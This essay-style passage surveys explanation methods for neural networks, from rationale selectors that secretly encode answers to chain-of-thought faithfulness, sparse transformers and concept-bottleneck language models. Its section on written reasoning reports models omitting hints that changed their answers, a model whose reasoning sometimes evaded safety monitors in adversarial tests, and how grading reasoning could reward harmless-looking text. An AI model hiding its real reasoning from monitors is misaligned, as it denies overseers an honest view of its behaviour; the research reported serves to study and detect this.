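Given the invented review "Muddy brown, no head, smells of wet cardboard.", the selector could work out that it is negative and keep only the full stop. For a positive review it could keep only a comma. The predictor would learn that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative", so its answers would be right even though the rationale was worthless. Training favours this code, because the penalty for a single comma is 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015, half the penalty for the phrase about the ruby colour. The leak in concept bottlenecks is similar, since values of 0.71 and 0.74 could stand for two species of crow.

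*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) warns of punctuation codes like this one, and of another code in which the selector keeps the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. It also shows a trained model tending towards such a code. From a review that called a beer cloudy and "pretty gross", the model kept a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no". Its selector received a predicted answer as an extra input, which made a code easier to learn.

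Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the problem is general. If the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution under joint training with a penalty on the number of features selected is to select at most one feature, whose position is enough to encode the answer. With noisier data, different selections can encode different probabilities.

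They then found such a code in L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. L2X identified 96.0% of handwritten digits from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image. A single pixel's value cannot distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have recognised the digit itself and used the pixel's position to pass that answer to the predictor.

To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on images in which each pixel is kept or hidden by a coin toss. Which pixels are kept does not depend on the digit, so the evaluator cannot learn the selector's code and can use only what the kept pixels reveal. Training a new model on the selector's own output would not work, because that model could learn the code too, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) also points out.

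REAL-X, the proposed remedy, trains the predictor the same way as the evaluator. The selector then has to find pixels that are informative to a predictor that has not learned any code from the selector. BASE-X is a control that uses the same techniques but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
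| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would get about 10%, so the pixels L2X selected contained almost no evidence about the digits. The first column doesn't show this, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked L2X.

Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

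A selector can also omit a reason without its selections looking like a deliberate code. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood value that rises when the heart is injured. If it is abnormal, a scan of the heart is the best guide to a patient's risk of dying, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then leave it out of the selection. The choice of image still reveals to the predictor whether troponin was abnormal, but the explanation omits the value that determined the choice. In artificial data of this kind, REAL-X always kept the deciding feature, while L2X kept it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

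EVAL-X does not catch every fake explanation. For film reviews, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built fakes that encode a model's prediction in words statistically tied to that prediction. With ten words, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy and the fakes passed the test. The evaluator counts words like "awful" as real evidence, even if the model reached its prediction in another way.

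### Making the leftovers useless

The comma code leaves all the negative words unselected. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a third network, which tries to predict the answer from the dropped words. The selector is penalized unless the third network does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. If the selector keeps only a full stop, the third network gets the answer right from words such as "muddy" and "wet cardboard", and the penalty rises. From the review of the gross beer, the full model kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

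*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proves that the combined loss is lowest when the selection is sufficient and compact and leaves too little evidence behind to support the prediction, but training may stop at a worse solution.

### When both networks settle for the wrong words

Joint training can go wrong even if the selector isn't encoding anything. Suppose the selector starts out by keeping the brewery's name, which is a fair guide to the rating, and the predictor learns to use the names. If the selector then picks "muddy" instead, that is a better word, but the predictor has not been trained on it and does badly, so training pushes the selector back to the brewery's name.

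*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) named this problem interlocking. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) explains that the loss is concave in the selector's behaviour, even when the predictor always adapts as well as it can. Selecting a mixture of brewery names and good words can therefore give a higher loss than selecting either alone, so if the selector starts by favouring brewery names, its loss has to rise before it can fall.

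The 2021 work proposed A2R, which adds a second predictor that sees every word, each weighted by the selector's probability of keeping it. This predictor gets at least some training on "muddy", so it can signal that the word is useful. Its loss curves the other way, which offsets the hump. But the strength of this offset has to be tuned, and *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization* notes that A2R cannot guarantee an escape. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) builds on A2R by using a larger language model, BERT, as the selector and adding noise during training.

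Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that all such fixes only reduce the problem. Their GenSPP trains the two parts separately and finds a selector by genetic search, which varies a pool of candidates and keeps the best. It beat several earlier methods on one artificial and one real data set. However, a better search does not remove the comma code. The code scores very well under the original loss, so a search that never gets stuck might be more likely to find it.

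### Attention keeps everything

Attention also marks some words as more important than others, but drops none of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* treats selection and attention as weighted sums that differ only in the limits on the weights. A selector's weights are 0 or 1, while attention weights can be any positive numbers that add up to 1, so a word with a weight of 0.01 still has some influence.

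The recurrent networks at the centre of the dispute read a text in order and build a vector for each word, which can also contain information about neighbouring words. The weights apply to these vectors rather than to the words themselves. A high weight on "was" may therefore mean that its vector contains information about "waste", which appears slightly later in the text.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a network's answers. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sharply the output responds to the word, and how much it changes when the word is removed. They used a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the weights had an average correlation of about 0.37 with the first measure and 0.30 with the second. In a simpler network that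 does not mix words before weighting them, the correlation with the first measure rose to about 0.65, which suggests that the low correlation is largely due to the mixing.

Next they kept the trained network fixed and changed its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely affected the answer. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and such weights usually existed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones "was", yet the network gave the same answer. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determine the answer and moving attention away from them changed it.

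Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. Attention weights come from a trained part of the network, which Jain and Wallace had removed. They had then chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them.

In their own tests, they first set all the weights equal. This made almost no difference to performance on two sets of news articles, so those data could not be used to settle the question. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot from run to run, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

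They then trained a complete second network to give the same answers as the first with attention weights as different as possible. This largely succeeded. On film reviews, the second network performed as well as the first, although their weights differed by an average of 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Searching for alternative weights separately for each text allowed smaller changes in the answers, so Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easy the manipulation is, but it is possible.

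Wiegreffe and Pinter last tested whether the weights would help another model. They gave them to a simple network that processes each word in isolation, and measured the network's F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases it finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
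| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second network, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide in three of the four tasks, so they pick out informative words. The second network's weights were usually poor guides and sometimes worse than equal weights.

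This makes attention more meaningful than the first paper's title suggests, but not faithful. The second network reached the same answers while its weights emphasized unhelpful words, so reading those weights as its reasons would have been misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make people cautious if they are looking for a single faithful explanation, but argue that attention may still provide a plausible one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to post-hoc methods designed to produce them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) did not expect the debate to end soon.

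Jain and Wallace suggested hard selection as a solution, arguing that the selected words are responsible for the output by construction. That is true of the predictor, but the single pixel in L2X shows that the selection may reveal little about the whole model.

### Masks for pictures

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) applies selection inside an image network. At several stages, a small extra network takes the grid of features and assigns each cell a 0 or a 1, using the Gumbel trick. Only the cells marked 1 go on to the classifier. Training needs only the usual labels, not outlines of objects.

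For harder data, they add a penalty on the masked area, equal to the squared difference between the share of open cells and a target. The target starts at 100% and falls gradually to 35% or 25%. If 60% of cells are open and the target is 35%, the penalty is 0.25² = 0.0625. They multiply the penalty by 6 to bring it to a scale similar to that of the classification loss.

Alshami and colleagues tested the method on pictures in which water birds mostly appear against water during training but not in the test, much like the swapped backgrounds in the concept bottleneck experiments. They report that masking improved accuracy on these pictures and concentrated the evidence on the birds. The accuracy result is more persuasive, because they located the evidence with post-hoc methods such as Grad-CAM.

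Their description of the outcome, "what you see causes what you get", is too strong. Each cell already includes information from the surrounding picture, as in ProtoPNet, so an open cell on the bird may still contain traces of the water. The mask networks also take the whole scene as input and train together with the classifier, the same arrangement that allowed L2X to encode a digit in the position of one pixel. Testing the masks with an evaluator trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X, would show how much of the answer the open cells themselves contain.

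## Networks trained to explain themselves in words

A rationale can only point to parts of the input. A loan officer's reason, such as "this income is too irregular", may not appear anywhere in the application, so a network has to generate it. Designers usually train networks to do this on explanations written by people. These explanations are easy to read, but they may not accurately describe how the network reached its decision.

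### Reasons for naming a bird

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system of this kind for photographs of birds. An image network names the species correctly 84% of the time. A second network receives the image features and the predicted species, then writes a sentence word by word. For a western grebe, it might mention a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye.

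The training sentences came from people who had described the birds without trying to explain a classification. For each sentence, the main loss is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability the network gives the first word of the human sentence, p₂ is the probability it gives the second word after seeing the first, and so on. If a person wrote "bright red eye" and the network gives those words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Training reduces this loss by making the human wording more probable.

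Many accurate descriptions fit several bird species, so Hendricks and colleagues added a reward for being specific. During training, the generator writes a sentence and a separate classifier predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward is the probability the classifier gives to the correct species. "A white bird with grey wings" gets a low reward, while a sentence that mentions a rare red eye gets a higher one. The classifier identified the species from 59% of the finished system's sentences, compared with 22% for a system trained only to describe pictures.

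Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five systems generated for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system had an average rank of 2.78, modestly better than the description-only system's 3.11.

The sentences depend partly on the answer they are supposed to justify. When Hendricks and colleagues supplied a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a much more colourful bird, the sentence included colours that were not in the photograph. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) uses another network to check for this kind of error by testing whether phrases such as "red eye" match the image. But even if the bird has a red eye, that feature may have played no part in the classification. The researchers acknowledge this limit and call their sentences justifications, which show that the evidence fits the answer, rather than introspective explanations,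 which show how the network reached it.

### What the loss leaves out

This loss can produce the false explanation from the first section, where a network refused an applicant because of a postcode but gave three late payments as the reason. If loan officers' written reasons in the training records mention late payments, the loss is lowest when the network reproduces those words. The true explanation, "because of the postcode", would raise the loss.

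The formula contains only the human words and the probabilities the network gives them. It has no term for what determined the decision, so training favors text that resembles human explanations and is therefore plausible, whether or not it is faithful. The text may still be faithful, for instance if the network happens to use the officers' reasons for both tasks.

Training a network on the decision and the explanation together doesn't ensure that the explanation reflects how the network made the decision, because the two tasks can share most of the network and still use different information from it.

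### One label for the answer and the reason

*TED* (Teaching Explanations for Decisions; Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) replaces free text with a fixed list of reasons. The method is modeled on how a supervisor trains a new loan officer, by showing both the right decision and the reason for it. Each training example therefore includes an explanation as well as an answer.

The simplest version combines the answer and the reason into one label. "Refuse" and "too much debt" become the class "refuse: too much debt", while "refuse: unstable job" is a different class. Any ordinary classifier can learn these classes, and the software then splits the predicted class back into an answer and a reason. The lender can read all the possible reasons in advance, and they all use terms its own experts chose.

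Hind and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. The records had no explanations, so the researchers made some from two short rules for identifying good borrowers. Those rules predicted actual repayment with only 72% accuracy, and the researchers changed the outcomes that disagreed with the rules. A random forest then predicted the altered outcomes with 99.2% accuracy when trained on outcomes alone and 99.6% when trained on explanations as well. It chose the correct explanation 99.4% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their method of creating the data may have inflated these figures. The test shows that a forest can learn two simple rules, which is much easier than learning the varied reasons of real loan officers.

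Training a small neural network to give a reason for its noughts and crosses moves ("win", "block", "threat" or "empty") raised the accuracy of those moves from 96.5% to 97.4%. Adding explanations therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least on problems this simple.

The combined label ensures that the reason matches the answer, but the forest can still select "refuse: too much debt" based on the applicant's postcode, if many people there have debts. Hind and colleagues say that TED aims to replicate a human expert's reasoning rather than probe the model's. Reasons can also be hard to collect. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) points out that an officer can explain a refusal while making it, but may struggle to say from an old application why somebody later defaulted.

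### Answering first or explaining first

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected free-text explanations on a much larger scale, for about 570,000 pairs of sentences from an existing collection. In each pair, the second sentence either follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "an adult holds a stick" contradicts "an adult is walking away, empty-handed", because holding a stick uses the hands. Crowdworkers highlighted the words that mattered, then used them to write an explanation.

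Models could often guess the labels without understanding the pair of sentences, which was one reason to want explanations. A network that saw only the second sentence chose the correct label for 66 of 100 test pairs, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" tend to appear in contradictions. Correct explanations are much harder to produce from such clues. A similar network trained to write explanations from the second sentence alone scored less than 7 out of 100.

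Camburu and colleagues compared two orders. In the first, the network predicts the label, then writes an explanation with that label as its opening word. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses for the two tasks:

α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

An α of 0.6 was chosen because it gave the most accurate labels. In the second order, one network writes the explanation and a separately trained network chooses the label from that explanation alone.

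| Design | Correct labels | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain with attention, then predict | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The researchers graded the explanations by hand for the first 100 test pairs, counting only those with correct labels and giving partial credit for incomplete reasons. The sample is small, and the designs differed in more than order. The researchers selected the explain-first networks for the quality of their text, and the predict-first design lacked attention, which also helped. Still, the gap between the designs is large, and explaining first lowered label accuracy by only two to three percentage points.

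BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a text shares with reference texts, would not have revealed the problem with the predict-first explanations. They scored 22.4, almost the same as the 22.5 that one human explanation scored against two others. Yet they received barely a third of the marks.

When a model explains first, its label is based only on the explanation, because the label network receives no other input. But the label may not come from the explanation's meaning. Crowdworkers often used stock phrases such as "just because … doesn't mean …" for pairs in the "neither" group, so a network could recognise the label from the form of the sentence. This may help explain how the attention version could get a label right from a wrong or incomplete explanation.

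### Explanations that contradict each other

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for contradictions in the attention version. They trained another network to work backwards, from a first sentence and an explanation to a second sentence that might produce that explanation. They then reversed the meaning of one of the original network's explanations, by removing a "not" or swapping a stock phrase, and used the backward network to generate a second sentence for it. They ran the resulting input through the original network to check whether it produced the reversed explanation word for word.

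In one case, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. The network justified one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations. After removing duplicates and estimating how many inputs were realistic, Camburu and colleagues reduced the number to about 443. They had found none by scanning explanations by hand, so a few sensible examples are weak evidence that a system is consistent.

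Two explanations can contradict each other and both be faithful. A network might detect a dog in a picture when answering one question and miss it when answering another, so "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" would both describe what it used. In the snowboarding case, the label network did base its labels on the contradictory sentences, so the fault was in the decision itself, and the explanation helped to expose it.

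### The written reasoning of language models

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This resembles explaining first, but in the e-SNLI design the label network could read only the explanation. A language model generates its answer from both the question and the reasoning, so something in the question can influence the answer without appearing in the written steps.

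Reasoning models get further training through reinforcement learning, often with rewards for correct final answers. The model makes several attempts at a question, and a grader scores the answers. Suppose two of four attempts are right and earn 1 point each, and the other two earn 0. A common method subtracts the average score, 0.5, from each score, which leaves +0.5 for the correct attempts and −0.5 for the wrong ones. Training then makes every word of the correct attempts, including the reasoning, more probable and every word of the wrong ones less probable.

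Now suppose one correct attempt solves the problem, while the other copies the answer from a note in the question and adds a convincing derivation. Both get +0.5. The reward favours text that accompanies correct answers, whether or not it describes how the model found them. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the reward can favour reasoning that the answer depends on. It does not similarly favour a sentence admitting that the answer came from the note, because the answer would be correct without that sentence.

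### Testing the reasoning with hints

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and checked the reasoning in cases where the hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

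The Anthropic team also found that reinforcement learning on answers improved disclosure a little at first, but the improvement levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test with 12 models whose weights are public. The 498 questions covered general knowledge and graduate-level science, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 of 35,856 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as something the answer depended on. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases on average, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict this rate well.

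The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 39% in the Anthropic experiment and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possibly a later version of the model. A second scoring method, which searched for key phrases before consulting other judges, put the same model at 94.8%. Even a rate of 100% would show only that the reasoning included the hint, and the other steps could still be inaccurate.

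A person who reads only the final answer would usually miss the hint's influence. In a rougher count of key words, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined models' reasoning on standard test questions without them. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposite questions, with a different argument for each, similar to the contradictions in e-SNLI. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

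### Reasoning as something to monitor

A model's written reasoning can be useful for safety monitoring without being a complete explanation. If a plan to skip a required test appears in the reasoning, a monitor can catch it even if the text omits much of the computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. The study found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

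The newest evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In tests that pushed Astra to evade oversight, its reasoning sometimes contained too little for monitors to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's concern rests largely on such adversarial tests, and its broader evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely on reading their reasoning.

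If an automated grader saw a model's reasoning and gave lower scores to suspicious passages, the model could score higher by writing reasoning that looked harmless while behaving the same way. The reward would then depend on how the text looked, which is also the weakness of training on human sentences. OpenAI therefore tries to hide the reasoning from its graders. Its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* says that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, but that a limited amount of accidental grading affected some released models. The company fixed the reward systems involved and found no clear evidence that the accidental grading had made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis.

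Hiding the reasoning from graders removes one incentive to make it look good, but the reward still depends on the answer, so there is no new incentive to make the reasoning faithful.

### Training on measured facts

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, keep the usual word-by-word loss but change the text the model has to reproduce. They run an experiment on a model, then train an explainer to state the result. If the lender's network changed its answer to "approve" when the postcode was removed, the explainer would be trained to say so. The explanation "three late payments" would then have a high loss, however reasonable it sounded.

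They trained explainers for three tasks:

- **Describing internal features.** A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that becomes active for certain inputs. If it responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, the explainer should write something like "city names". The training descriptions came from an automated method that looks for text matching the feature's activity.
- **Predicting the effect of an internal change.** The researchers run a model on "Paris is the capital of", but replace some of its internal values with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to state whether the output changes, and to what.
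- **Predicting the effect of removing part of the input.** The model answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to state whether the answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be.

For the last two tasks, Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B explaining itself with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they had trained to explain Qwen. The table gives the share of completely correct explanations:

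| Task | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal change | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training accounted for most of the difference. Without it, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the answer changed in roughly half of them. But Qwen was also better than Llama at explaining Qwen, which Li and colleagues attribute to privileged access: a model can use information about its own internals that another model lacks.

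On the feature task, having similar internals may matter more than being the same model. The model under study was Llama-3.1-8B, and its explanations scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. Two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-trained version, scored 77.0 and 77.1, while Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. Having similar internals also reduces the data needed, as Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores with less than 1% of the training examples.

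These results don't yet show a model giving true reasons for its answers. Li and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to describe it, so strictly speaking the explanation is post-hoc. Training changes the copy's own computations, and nobody tested whether the copy could describe them. The facts it learns are also only as reliable as the methods that produced them, and the automated feature descriptions contained errors.

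The tasks are also narrow. Predicting how one hint affects a multiple-choice answer is much narrower than explaining a long argument or a loan decision with many interacting causes. More than a third of the predictions about internal changes were at least partly wrong, and readers could not tell which ones from the wording. Li and colleagues say that such explanations must always be checked against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

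## Language models trained to be readable inside

The explainers in the previous section describe a language model without changing its internal design. Some researchers instead change the design so that people can read some of the model's calculations directly.

Most current language models are transformers, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and units called neurons process each token's list separately. These parts are connected by learned numbers called weights. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron connects to every number in the list, so a single concept can be spread over many neurons that are also used for other concepts.

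### Holding most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI to predict Python code, in which each neuron has only a few connections. After each training step, the software set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. All the weights could be nonzero at first, and the number allowed fell over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

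The surviving connections are the same for every input, so in principle a person could read them all in advance, as with a purely transparent model. But even a sparse model has far too many connections for anyone to do this, so Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can do a given task.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a search switched off as many parts of the model as possible by fixing them at their average values. The search had to keep the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model does depend on it.

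This search is a post-hoc step, but unlike LIME, it finds weights that the model itself uses.

### How one circuit closes a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Each node is a neuron or a single channel for reading or writing information.

In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.

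A later attention layer then uses both signals. Attention compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and the strength of the match decides how much of each earlier token's "value" to copy. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. Suppose the opening mark gets a match score of 5 and four other tokens get 0. The opening mark's share of the attention is:

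e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) = 0.97

If its value is +1, for a double mark, the current token receives +0.97 and the model predicts a double mark. For a single mark, the token receives −0.97 and the model predicts a single mark.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of these neurons and channels have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

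### Predicting the model's mistakes

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

That method should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.20, so the model closes it correctly. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should predict one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model on long nested lists, and it made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also got the sparse model to put two brackets after a simple list by adding a comment with unmatched brackets before it. These tests are good evidence for the explanation because it predicted errors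 on new inputs.

The evidence covers only a few simple behaviours. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit would be hard to find without a task to guide the search. The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant parts with values from other texts instead of with their averages.

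*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether weights can be interpreted without first choosing a task. It studies the OpenAI design and other small models, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered irregularly. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built to multiply these blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion.

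Most of the experiments used models with eight layers that read at most 256 tokens at a time. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. But Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI announced the work in November 2025 in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which presents it as a way to understand how models work.

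A sparse model might also help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The sparse model here is a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so it can be faithful only if the bridges translate accurately.

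### Concept layers for text

A less demanding, hybrid approach leaves most of the transformer opaque and makes only its last steps readable. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) presents CB-LLM, which builds a concept bottleneck into a language model, with a weighted sum as the final step. For a news classifier, the concepts might describe typical features of sports or business stories.

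In CB-LLM, an external language model proposes the concepts. An earlier design, the Text Bottleneck Model, used GPT-4 both to propose concepts and to label every text. Labeling took several queries per text, which limited its experiments to 250 texts from each data set. CB-LLM labels texts without these queries and can handle data sets of more than 500,000 texts. Its developers report the same accuracy as an ordinary black-box model.

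CB-LLM can also generate text, but a short list of concepts can't determine every next word. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the design adds an unlabelled channel beside the concepts and uses adversarial training to remove concept information from it. This makes it harder for the model to bypass a concept, but the channel's remaining information is still unlabelled. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that each set of concepts suits only one task and that the readable part comes only at the last layer.

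### How Steerling-8B gets its concepts

The company Guide Labs applied the same idea to Steerling, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its input, to human concepts and to its training data. A technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gave the details in June. All the Steerling results below are the company's own measurements.

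No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so Guide Labs built one. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model tag each passage with topics, tone and purpose. The model produced about 14 million different tags, which software grouped into more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger". A smaller annotator model then labelled the whole training text.

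The labels apply to passages, not to individual tokens. Suppose Steerling estimates the probability of "Risk and Danger" at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for the three tokens of a very short passage. Training combines them into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.93

If the passage has the label, the loss for this estimate is low even when the concept is strongest at the wrong token. A short extra training stage therefore used labels for individual tokens.

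Machines made nearly all of these labels. A language model rated the original tags for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, giving them an average of 3.62, and people rated a small sample about 0.4 points higher. Guide Labs counted any score of 2 or more as a success, which is a lenient standard for labels meant to explain a model.

### What passes through the concepts

Before predicting a token, Steerling splits the transformer's final list of numbers into three parts:

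final list = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a fixed list of numbers, which the model multiplies by the concept's estimated strength. The last step is linear, so the score for every possible next token also splits exactly into these parts. In one demonstration, someone asked whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to part of the reply were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

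In normal use, the three parts add up exactly to the transformer's original list because the remainder is defined as whatever is left after subtracting the concepts. The sum would be exact even if every concept had the wrong name, so it isn't evidence that the names are right. The prediction is also the same as it would be without the split. Information can therefore affect the prediction through the remainder without passing through the concepts, which a strict concept bottleneck doesn't allow.

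Training discourages this by randomly blanking out part of the remainder. Guide Labs also tried removing the remainder altogether, but the model lost too much ability. In the finished model, the company attributes 87.6% of the prediction to concepts, using this formula:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

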